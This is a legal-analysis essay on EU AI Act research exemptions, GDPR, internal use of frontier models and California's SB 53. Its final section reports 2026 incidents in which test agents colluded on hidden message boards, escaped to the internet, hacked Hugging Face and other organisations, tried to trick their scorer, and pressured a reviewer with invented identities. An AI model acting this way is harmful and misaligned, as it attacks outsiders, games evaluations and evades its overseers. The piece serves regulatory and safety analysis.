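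The EDPB adopted this text for public consultation on 15 April 2026. The consultation closed on 25 June, and Legal 500 still describes the guidelines as not final.

Research that counts as scientific under the GDPR may not qualify under the AI Act. Recital 159 of the GDPR interprets scientific research broadly "for the purposes of this Regulation" and expressly includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Recital 25 of the AI Act, by contrast, separates science from product-oriented research. Under the GDPR, the EDPB allows a project to pursue commercial interests alongside knowledge, but Article 2(6) of the AI Act requires science to be the "sole purpose".

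The two labels also have different consequences. A hospital that qualifies as a researcher under the GDPR must still protect its patients' data, and the relaxed rules apply only if it has appropriate safeguards. The AI Act does not apply at all to a system that qualifies under Article 2(6). A broad definition of research therefore removes much less public protection under the GDPR than under the AI Act, and a court would have good reason to read the same words more narrowly in the AI Act.

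The six factors could still influence a judge. The EDPB drew them from elements common to many sources, including Recital 25 of the AI Act. A team that cannot show a method, independence or any intention to share its results will struggle to justify calling its work scientific research under either law.

### What "sole purpose" requires

Kostov (2026) reads "sole purpose" as the phrase that separates science from more product-oriented work, and notes that the exemption can seem insufficient to protect scientific freedom even though it exempts qualifying research entirely. Pistillo adds that the word "specifically" points to systems custom-built for science. On both readings, a system with a mixed purpose doesn't qualify. If the company's interpretability model also screens customer messages for fraud, it loses the exemption, however good the science.

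Article 2(6) does not state when to assess a developer's purpose, which can change. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (*npj Digital Medicine*), Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) describe a system meant to detect melanoma from photographs of patients' skin. Halfway through development, its makers abandon plans for clinical use, finish it as a research tool and use it only for research. Meszaros and colleagues consider it unclear whether the exemption applies, because the makers did not develop the system solely for science from beginning to end, but they also say that refusing the exemption would not be logical.

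Article 2(8) exempted the makers' work on the melanoma tool while they still intended it for clinical use, so the Act did not regulate that work. A regulator could sensibly assess "specifically developed" when the system enters service, by the purpose for which its makers completed it, and the tool would then qualify for the research exemption. A stricter regulator could insist that it was first developed as a diagnostic system. The makers' best protection would be a dated record of their decision to change the tool's purpose.

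Michèle Finck, a law professor at Tübingen, examined these problems in *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025). Wernick and Meding, also at Tübingen, cite her for the view that the exemption is precarious in practice. This is partly because, as Colonna points out, research partners cannot easily foresee when their work becomes product development, and may find out only after they have begun relying on the exemption. Like Wernick and Meding, Finck wants the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation.

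This criticism applies most strongly to the partnership. The efficiency project was never likely to qualify, and the interpretability study can probably keep its exemption by not using its model for other work. The partners cannot control the risk so easily, because each depends on what the other does. If the start-up's product team begins using the bias detector to check new releases, the university's system may gain a second purpose without any academic agreeing to it. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders require a company partner, so academics cannot always avoid this risk by working alone.

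Meszaros and colleagues also worry about regulatory arbitrage, because original intent is hard to prove. They would treat whether an organisation is public or private only as an indication, and ask whether the activity itself is exclusively scientific. As a safeguard, they suggest a transparency requirement for research projects with private partners, which would give regulators information to compare with the eventual product.

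### Whether an upload places a model on the market

Machine-learning researchers often publish their code and models along with their papers, usually on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face, so that others can check and extend the work. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, encourages this. In a position paper for ICML, another main conference, Wernick and Meding argue that doing so may end the exemption.

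One argument holds that publishing a model can end the exemption. Placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity but no payment, so a free download can be enough, and the Article 2(8) exemption ends at that point. On this reading, Article 2(6) does not apply either, because it covers only systems developed and "put into service" for science. A laboratory can therefore be exempt while it uses a model internally, but it loses the exemption if it uploads the model.

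Researchers might reply that uploading a model is part of research. Wernick and Meding test this against the Oxford dictionary's definition of research as systematic investigation aimed at contributing to knowledge. A team can finish such an investigation without uploading anything, so under this definition the upload comes after the research. That seems too strict for a field in which other scientists may be unable to verify a result without the model, and the EDPB counts sharing results as a characteristic of science. However, the EDPB's criteria address what counts as research, while the exemption in Article 2(6) also depends on how the system reached its users.

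Publishing a demonstration on a website may be legally riskier than publishing the model's weights, because adding an interface probably turns the model into a system, and the high-risk duties apply to systems.

Meszaros and colleagues read Article 2(6) more broadly, as covering systems that developers put into service or place on the market solely for research. Their reading would protect a release limited to scientists. That makes practical sense, because giving a model to ten laboratories for study is not obviously more dangerous than using it in one. But the wording better supports Wernick and Meding's narrower reading, since Article 2(6) does not mention the market, while Article 2(8) mentions both placing systems on the market and putting them into service.

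Even the generous reading of the exemption would not cover an unrestricted public release of a model. Hacker, Engel and Mauer, quoted by Pistillo, argued in 2023 that a public release is unlikely to have research as its sole purpose, since anyone can use the model for something else.

#### What makes an activity commercial

Much depends on what counts as "commercial activity", which the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, describes as supplying goods in a business-related context. Authorities decide case by case, considering how regularly the goods are supplied, the characteristics of the goods and the supplier, and the supplier's intentions. A non-profit body can engage in commercial activity, but a charity or hobbyist who supplies goods only occasionally does not.

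A doctoral student who uploads one model with one paper looks more like a hobbyist than a business. Wernick and Meding nevertheless think "commercial" should have a broader meaning in the AI Act, one that includes professional activity in general. They argue that ordinary product law deals with health and safety, but the Act also protects fundamental rights. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities, and many high-risk uses, such as policing and border control, are state functions. If "commercial" excluded every public body, the Act would leave out much of what it is meant to regulate.

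This last argument is weaker than it seems, because the Act can cover a police force that builds its own facial recognition system on the ground that the force puts the system into service, which does not require commercial activity. A court could therefore give "commercial" its usual meaning without exempting the police. Those left outside the Act would mainly be public or non-profit bodies that release something for others to use outside a business context, and the Blue Guide already allows a similar gap in its hobbyist example.

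The outcome would then depend on who uploads and how often. A university group that shares a classifier once has a good argument that it has placed nothing on the market. That argument is weak for a company laboratory that regularly publishes models under the company's name, even if its researchers see themselves as academics. The partnership falls between the two. With a start-up as co-author, an authority could easily find a business context, and Bizzaro and Napolitano firmly hold that products passed to external users come under the Act's requirements.

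Publishing has no legal effect unless the Act regulates what the researchers publish. The interpretability team could probably upload its small model without taking on any duties under the Act, because the model is neither general-purpose nor part of a high-risk system. The efficiency project publishes nothing. The partners face the greatest legal risk if they release a modified general-purpose model capable enough to make them its provider, or a bias detector they describe as suitable for checking job applications. Wernick and Meding also warn that an early upload could make the Act's duties apply sooner to a company's whole development project, even if the company intended to comply at launch.

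### Open-source licences and research-only labels

The Act has separate exceptions for free and open-source software, but they do not cover high-risk or banned systems. A provider that releases a general-purpose model under an open licence is exempt from some documentation duties but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. This relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. Many uploads would not qualify as open source, because putting files on GitHub does not by itself give them an open-source licence.

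Wernick and Meding suggest three ways for researchers to reduce the risk under the present text. Researchers could upload only a model's weights, without an interface, because the high-risk duties arguably apply to systems, not models. They could also state that the model's intended purpose is scientific research, perhaps labelling it a "pre-compliant research publication". Anyone who later turned the model into recruitment software would then take on the provider's duties. Finally, they could release the model under a licence that prohibits dangerous uses.

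These methods can work against each other. A research-only licence does not count as open source under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, so a team that adds this restriction to look more scientific loses the open-source relief. The guidelines do allow narrower terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights. Wernick and Meding concede that a statement of purpose would not help where a system's dangers are obvious, and may not be enough for general-purpose models, whose classification does not depend on purpose.

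The Commission's 2026 draft on high-risk systems, under which all of a provider's materials are read together, partly supports the second method. A research-only notice would carry some weight on a page that is written for scientists and includes evaluation results and a list of known faults.

None of this gives researchers certainty, so Wernick and Meding want the Commission to clarify how a model differs from a system, when academic publication triggers the Act, whether disclaimers and licences that limit use to research are valid, and how the exemptions apply to banned, high-risk and general-purpose AI. They also want researchers who must comply to get the concessions the Act gives small companies, such as simpler documentation, provided this does not help commercial developers. That condition will be hard to draft because some of the most useful open models come from companies.

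### The view that the Act leaves research alone

Other scholars and the Commission express less concern about how the Act affects research. Wernick and Meding quote Alessandro Mantelero, an Italian law professor, as writing that the Act is "largely not applicable to research activities". They also cite the Commission's statement on its website that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before the result is marketed or put into operation.

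The Commission's assurance does not contradict Wernick and Meding. They agree that earlier work is exempt but disagree about whether a scientist loses the exemption by uploading a model. Mantelero's statement may well be accurate for most research, since most research AI belongs to no regulated category, but it does not help the few groups whose work does.

Stronger arguments for exempting academic publication come from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom of science, and Recital 25, which states that the Act should not otherwise affect scientific research before release. A court could therefore refuse to treat the Act's silence about academic publication as a decision to regulate it. Wernick and Meding answer that the legislators protected science through specific exemptions, which do not mention publishing. But courts also interpret exemptions in the light of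 the Charter, and a rule that discouraged scientists from letting others check their results would need a better justification than the lack of any mention of publishing.

Another argument is that the Act is primarily a product safety law, and a research model is not a finished product. Wernick and Meding respond that the Act also protects fundamental rights, and that it is hard to say when an AI system is finished if the definition of one allows for adaptation after deployment. Their response is persuasive for a working system that strangers can use, but less so for a half-trained network that a laboratory uploads so colleagues can reproduce a graph.

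Wernick and Meding estimate a more than 50 per cent chance that the Act will influence research. They base this mainly on experience with the GDPR, whose effects on medical research emerged gradually. They also admit that regulators are unlikely to prioritise enforcement against research organisations. The more immediate danger is that university lawyers, given an unclear rule and large maximum fines, will advise against publishing models that the Act does not cover.

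### Medicine

These problems are most serious for medical researchers, because many of their systems would be high-risk as products and their work often involves companies and live patients. The data protection test is relatively easy for them to meet. The EDPB gives the example of a drug company that runs a clinical trial for a rare disease, hires qualified researchers, submits its plan to an ethics committee and publishes the results. This counts as scientific research under the GDPR, even though the company hopes to sell the drug.

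A sponsor's money can still undermine the claim that a study is scientific research. Legal 500 describes a 2013 Finnish case, decided under older national rules, in which the Supreme Administrative Court accepted that drug company funding did not by itself prevent a study from being scientific. But the court upheld a refusal to release register data because the study's primary scientific aims had not been sufficiently established, given the sponsor's influence and limitations in the design. Like the judges in the whaling case, the Finnish court considered the study's design as well as what the sponsor called it.

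The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations, the drug companies' trade body, says that AI tools used solely to research and develop medicines fall under the AI Act's research exemption, and that other uses in this field are generally not high-risk.

Recital 25 supports the industry's case more than critics of commercial research might expect, because it refers to product-oriented research "regarding AI systems or models", where the product is apparently the AI. On that reading, a company that builds software to search for molecules and never supplies the software to anyone is developing a drug for sale but not an AI product. Pistillo's comparison with REACH makes the same work look less scientific, because chemicals law treats developing a new substance for the market as product research. The dispute may matter little for molecule searches, which are not among the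 Act's high-risk uses. It matters more for software that helps select patients or set their doses, which may count as a medical device.

Many such tools will also run on a general-purpose model that was not built for science. Pistillo notes that Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", and that the "or" could mean a custom-built scientific system qualifies even if the model inside it does not, but he leaves the question open. If such a system did not qualify, laboratories would have to train their own models to be sure of the exemption, and few could afford to.

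In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national device experts, and the AI Board, which represents member states under the AI Act, published joint guidance on how the Act works alongside EU medical device law. The guidance treats the two as complementary, so a manufacturer may have to satisfy both. It evidently did not settle what counts as scientific research, because the Commission still saw a need for guidelines on the exemptions later that year.

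#### Silent trials and possible evasion

It is still unsettled whether a silent trial counts as real-world testing. Meszaros and colleagues would decide based on the system's intended purpose. If the developer designed it to diagnose patients, running it on a ward may amount to testing it for that purpose, even if no doctor sees the output. If the developer is only checking the hardware, data transfer or the system's resistance to noise, the work may still be laboratory development.

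This gives hospitals some practical guidance, but it could treat a harmless comparison of hidden predictions with later diagnoses as strictly as a trial that changes treatment. The argument for treating them alike is that the device is in the room, recording real consultations. But data protection law already covers the recording, and the AI Act's safeguard that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions serves no purpose when the system makes no decisions.

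Meszaros and colleagues also set out hypothetical ways in which a developer might run a real-world test and call it laboratory research:

- A Belgian company collects data to train a model and hires a company in India to test the model on patients there.
- A developer claims to use a closed simulation but regularly feeds small amounts of live data into it.
- A developer divides a diagnostic platform into three systems, submits the one that prepares images for real-world testing, and keeps the two that make diagnoses in the laboratory, where they benefit from the test without appearing in it.
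- A device in a hospital room streams conversations between doctors and patients to a laboratory, where the developer tests its predictions out of sight.

They think such schemes are unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. That seems right for the hospital device and the divided platform, but less convincing for the test in India. If the patients, doctors and predictions are all outside the EU, the Act may not apply to the trial itself, even if the results later support a European product. The patients' protection would then depend on Indian law.

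A strict reading could also harm non-profit groups. Meszaros and colleagues mention some that build models for disease prediction or disaster response and give them to governments for free. If that counts as ordinary use, a group with no commercial aim could face all the duties for a high-risk system, and for-profit companies, mostly from outside the EU, might take its place.

### The Commission's promised guidance

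As of early October 2026, the Commission appears not to have published the guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8) that it had in mind when it proposed the Digital Omnibus. Its guidelines on general-purpose models and its draft guidelines on high-risk classification touch on related questions, but neither defines scientific research for the purposes of Article 2(6).

The Commission could settle some of these disputes through guidelines. It could state that an occasional academic upload is not a commercial activity, or that a silent trial that does not affect care remains laboratory work, and national authorities would probably follow. Extending Article 2(6) to models that researchers place on the market would be harder, because the article does not mention them and guidelines cannot amend the Act. If the EU wants scientists to be able to publish regulated models freely, legislators may have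 to add the exemption to the Act.

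## Research models used inside the companies that built them

If a company keeps its model private, the question of whether an upload ends the research exemption does not arise, but its staff may still use the model in their work. An exemption that depends on a model's stage, such as Article 2(8) of the AI Act, is based on the assumption that a developer first builds a model and then uses it. At the largest AI companies, these stages now overlap because engineers give real tasks to models that are still in training. These tasks can include helping to build the next model.

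### Work done before release

Companies' own documents describe staff using models before release. Pistillo cites Anthropic's account of giving its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more of them used it over time. Anthropic also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before releasing it, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. According to Pistillo, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A law that applies only from release does not cover those two months of internal use, or any use of a model that the company never releases.

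The companies have also given their own accounts of how close their models come to doing AI research by themselves. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Pistillo quotes, Anthropic called it plausible that models with highly effective supporting software "may not be very far away" from fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It reported that Opus 4.5 could not do so. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote of getting closer to AI systems that can improve themselves, known as recursive self-improvement.

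Safety researchers worry that AI systems that design their successors could improve faster than people can understand or control them. The companies include this possibility in their safety policies. Google DeepMind, for example, has a threshold for a model that could replace any team at Google working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A developer could still call such a system a research model, because it does research and the company hasn't released it.

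### Four routes into the AI Act

The AI Act does not expressly mention internal use of this kind. Pistillo finds four ways that Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, could still cover an internal AI system, but he calls the question open.

The strongest argument that the Act covers internal systems rests on the term "putting into service". The Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". It does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that the word means making something available. On that reading, a company that gives its Paris engineers an internal coding agent has put the agent into service. The company could object that an internal tool has no sales material or instructions to establish an intended purpose. That objection is weak because technical documentation can also establish the purpose, and because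 the words "own use" would have little effect if the Act excluded a provider's internal systems.

"Placing on the market" is a much less convincing basis for covering internal use. It requires a commercial activity, which the Commission's Blue Guide describes broadly. Pistillo adds that a 2023 regulation on goods linked to deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. On that reading, a company could place a system on the market by giving it to its own staff.

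The obvious objection to Pistillo's broad reading is the ordinary meaning of "market", since a bakery that feeds its staff has not put that bread on the market. Pistillo admits to doubts on this point, and notes that his reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. He also cites the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But the full example supports a narrower claim than his. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reproduces it, the example covers internal use only if the company needs it to supply outsiders with a product or service, or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

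The Act also covers deployers established or located in the EU, wherever the system was built, and its definition of a deployer does not exclude developers who use their own systems. If an American company makes a coding agent available to staff worldwide, its Dublin office could be a deployer. This coverage probably applies only after the system has been put into service, since the Commission's guidelines on banned practices describe "use" as happening after a system is placed on the market or put into service.

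The last way the Act could apply is through the system's output, since it covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the output within it. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who use them in their work. The Act's wording fits this case, because outputs include content and recommendations and the Act does not distinguish internal from external systems. But this reading would make the rule very broad, since a company could come under the Act because an engineer in Berlin used one function that an agent in Seattle had written. A court might therefore look for a closer connection.

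*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research of an earlier version of the argument, concludes that using a model or system inside a company triggers the Act just as releasing it does. It places planning, pre-training and later training outside the Act because they come before any use. By May 2026 Pistillo was more cautious, writing that Article 2(8) might exempt all of these activities or only some. The caution seems right if staff use snapshots of a model while its training continues, because the company could say that the model is still in development and an authority could answer that the snapshot is in service.

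### From the internal system to the model inside it

Even if the Act covers an internal research agent as a system, it would require almost nothing of it, because automating AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties that matter most for a very capable model concern systemic risk, and they apply to providers of general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

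Pistillo uses Recital 97 to get from the system to the model. His argument has three steps:

1. A company that wants research done by a general-purpose model has to give it more than a prompt. The model needs software, computing power, access to the company's code and permission to change things. With these additions it forms part of an AI system.
2. The company puts that system into service when its staff in the EU begin to use it.
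3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for general-purpose models then apply as well.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, shows why the opening step is realistic. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve made data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on. The argument does not apply to internal models that are not general-purpose, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

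The step that relies on Recital 97 is the most vulnerable. Pistillo himself argues, about the wider exemption for scientists in Recital 109, that a recital cannot override a law's articles, and a developer could use the same principle against him. A court can follow Recital 97 if it merely explains what placing a model on the market means, but not if it adds putting a model into service to an article that leaves this out. Another difficulty is that the recital describes the model duties as continuing to apply, which suggests that its drafters may have been thinking of models already subject to them.

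He also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would oddly cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on a more capable and possibly more dangerous model. This is a good reason to cover the systems, but a weaker reason to cover the models, because a court could apply the rules for systems without applying the separate duties for models.

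#### The research carve-out in Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) exempts a research model only until its developer places it on the market, which can make the argument circular. A developer could say that its research model is not a general-purpose model, so a recital about placing general-purpose models on the market does not apply. Pistillo's side could answer that building the model into a working system places it on the market, so the exemption has already ended.

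Neither answer follows from the wording alone. The developer's answer is weaker when 2,000 employees rely on the agent every day than when a few engineers are testing it for faults, because the employees are using it to do other work, even if that work is also research.

#### The exception for internal processes

Recital 97 of the European Union's text contains a more direct objection, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. Under the recital, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception applies even if the model would otherwise count as placed on the market under the integration rule.

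Whether AI research is such a process depends on what "essential" means. A company can keep serving its customers if its research agent breaks down for a month, so the agent is not essential to providing the current service, though it may be essential to developing next year's. A company that tells the public that automated research is central to its plans would struggle to argue that the agent is dispensable, but the recital refers to "providing" a product, which is arguably different from developing one. The rights condition could also matter, for example if the agent reads customers' private conversations to find weaknesses in the current model.

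The exception may not help the developers of the largest models, because under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Most models that can automate much AI research probably exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold for that category. A developer could still reply that no duty is "relevant" until the Act covers the model, but the recital's wording makes it harder to argue that legislators wanted to fully exempt powerful models used only inside a company.

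#### How strong the argument is

There is a strong case for covering an internal system used by staff in the EU, because the definition of "putting into service" refers to the provider's own use. A research agent is also clearly a system and not just a model. Applying the model duties is plausible but much less certain, because it depends on a recital that has an exception. The broad reading of "placing on the market" adds little that a cautious authority would want to rely on. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

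The European Commission has partly committed itself to the guidelines. Its *General FAQ* repeats their example of internal processes, with both conditions, and says the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A case could still fail because of location, since the final guidelines tie every example of placing on the market to the EU market, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes. An agent that works only in California and sends nothing to Europe would be outside the Act on any of these readings.

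### What the Code of Practice asks for before release

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which several large developers have signed, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Its safety and security chapter, which Pistillo quotes at length, covers much of what happens before release. Signatories undertake to assess and reduce systemic risks along "the entire model lifecycle", including during development, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

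The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories prepare a report on each model describing how they have used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, including any other AI systems they will use to do so. An official could learn from these reports that a company is using its current model to train its next one.

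These commitments help most with a model that the company intends to release. If the launch is planned for October and staff begin using the model in August, the company should already be assessing the risks of that use. The Code helps less with a model that the company plans to use only internally, because a signatory could argue that such a model is outside the Act and therefore outside the Code, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope. Pistillo warns against confusing the question of what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers with the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company.

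If the Act covers internal models, signatories would have to test them for the ability to automate AI research. Some companies already test their released models for this ability, but the models doing the research are internal and may be newer and more capable.

### What SB 53 requires for internal use

California's SB 53 explicitly requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The framework must also explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reads this as requiring the company to explain why it considers its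 safeguards adequate before that use begins.

The definition of catastrophic risk can apply to models used only inside the company that built them. It covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and concerns single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. In the incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The last two could happen even if no one outside the company had ever had access to the model.

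Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's form for reporting critical safety incidents includes a question about whether internal use was involved. A large developer that fails to send the summaries or follow its own framework faces civil penalties under the law.

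The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, removing these assessments from public disclosure was one of the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Secrecy is reasonable in one respect, since a description of how a model escaped monitoring could help someone repeat it, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the quality of a company's assessment. The bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, according to the same analysis. The law also does not define "extensively", so a company has some freedom to decide when its internal review is due.

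Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in San Francisco. It plans to use the model only as an internal research agent and has an office in Dublin. Leaving aside the exemption for science in Article 2(6), the two laws would apply roughly as follows:

| What happens | AI Act, if Pistillo is right | AI Act, if placing a model on the market requires outside supply | SB 53 |
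|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model and nobody uses it yet | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, including the framework and incident reports |
| Staff in San Francisco use the agent, and nothing reaches the EU | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, including summaries of internal risk assessments |
| Engineers in Dublin use code that the agent wrote | System covered; model unclear | System possibly covered; model not | Same duties |
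| Engineers in Dublin use the agent themselves | System and model covered | System covered; model not | Same duties |

In the third row, the model's position is unclear because the rule on outputs used in the EU mentions only systems. The second row shows the sharpest contrast with SB 53. The agent could do a large part of the company's research in San Francisco, and the Act would give EU authorities no right to hear about it unless the company also planned to release the model in Europe.

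### Is an automated researcher "for research"?

A company could accept that it has put its agent into service and claim the exemption in Article 2(6), arguing that the agent only does research. Article 2(8) would not protect the agent because, as Pistillo explains, that article covers research on a system before its use, not research the system carries out. When the agent helps build a new model, Article 2(8) may exempt the work on that model, but the agent itself needs the exemption in Article 2(6).

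The answer then depends on whether a court classifies the agent by what it does or by what it produces. An agent that forms hypotheses, runs experiments and analyses the results is plainly doing research. If the court goes by what the agent does, it does not matter that the company using it hopes to make money, just as a microscope is still a scientific instrument when a drug company owns it.

On the product view, the court would ask what the results are used for. Drawing on a comparison with chemicals law, Pistillo treats work that improves AI capabilities, products or training methods as product-oriented. An agent used mainly to make the next commercial model cheaper to train would not qualify, however scientific its methods. AlphaEvolve would not qualify either if the company's account of its work on data centres and AI training is accurate, though it might on the activity view, since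 discovering better algorithms is research.

The AI Act's wording favours the product view, though not conclusively. Recital 25 refers to product-oriented research "regarding AI systems or models", which describes building a commercial successor quite well. The recital also leaves some systems used for research under the Act, so doing research cannot be enough by itself to exempt a system. This is the opposite of the American patent cases, in which the prospect of a new drug brought an experiment within the safe harbour. A company defending the activity view could point out that the Act never defines scientific research, and that a discovery about how models learn is knowledge even if someone later sells a model based on it.

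Most agents would probably not qualify on either view because their owners use them for too many things. An agent that studies neural networks but also repairs the company's billing software does not have science as its sole purpose. The case is harder when a company reserves an agent for studying how models work, and its engineers then use the findings to improve the next release. A court that classifies by product would need to know how the company used those findings, so the agent's task records and the engineers' design notes would be better evidence than the name of the team that runs it.

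## Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Exemptions by stage assume that a model cannot harm outsiders before its developer releases it. In late July 2026, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against real companies and people. All three were measuring how well agents could attack computers. They had removed some of the protections in customers' versions because testing with them in place would not show what the model itself can do.

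### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident involved the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running 898 hacking exercises on several models, mainly an internal research model that it never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but agents left one another messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass. Of the exercises the agents discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

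Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring detected agents inside the company's research network. Staff linked them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and OpenAI announced the link publicly on 21 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

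Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose those dates. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the breach. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that one of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. A regulator would most want to know whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests then, but the independent investigators had no mandate to answer that question.

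### Anthropic and the UK institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The tests ran in environments built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

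Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well they act as their developer intends). That is convincing where a model believed it was in a simulation, but less so for Opus 4.7, which identified the system as real in all four of its runs and continued.

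AISI's case differs because it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It stresses that no agent broke out of its test environment, and it cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

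AISI, a public body with no products to sell, reported similar behaviour and its own mistakes. That makes it harder to believe that the two companies staged a publicity stunt to show off their products, as some commentators suspected, according to Pinsent Masons.

Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* lists six more incidents involving unreleased models, including agents misusing credentials and moving files online. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website.

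### What the figures count

| Case | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 of 1,200 agents | Agents that used the message board, not all agents under test |
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 runs | Past test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access |
| AISI | 10 of 122 runs | Runs of one challenge with internet access allowed and safeguards off |

Anthropic's figure works out to about one run in 23,500 and AISI's to about one in 12, nearly 2,000 times higher. Neither figure measures how often AI tests go wrong in general. Anthropic counted every run with a possible route to the internet, whatever the task, while AISI used a hard challenge and sometimes gave agents faulty instructions that made it look impossible. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

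The cases also came to light because three organisations checked and published what they found. Nobody knows how many others have not checked. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably concludes in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

A legislator can decide whether to exempt everything before release without knowing how often containment fails. The cases show that it can fail because of flaws nobody knew about, a misunderstanding with a contractor, or a deliberate choice that made sense for weaker models. The third cause is the biggest problem for an exemption based on stage of development, because AISI's test environment worked as designed.

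### Whether an escaped test is real-world testing

No court or authority appears to have classified these events under the AI Act. The argument below relies on the Act's wording and assumes a developer in Paris to avoid questions about location.

Article 2(8) exempts work before release but not real-world testing. A test in which an agent gets into another company's servers meets part of the definition of real-world testing in Article 3(57), because it is temporary and the agent has left the simulation. It does not meet the rest, because breaking into Hugging Face was not the system's intended purpose, and the developer was measuring a dangerous ability, not checking compliance with the Act.

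AISI's runs come closer, since the institute chose to connect its agents to the internet. But it was testing the limits of what the models could do, rather than the use their providers supply them for.

On this reading, the exemption in Article 2(8) still applies after the escape, which is an odd result. The start-up testing its exam-marking software in a school needs an approved plan and must report any serious incident, but the testing rules impose neither requirement on a laboratory whose agents break into a stranger's network, because the laboratory did not mean to test anything there.

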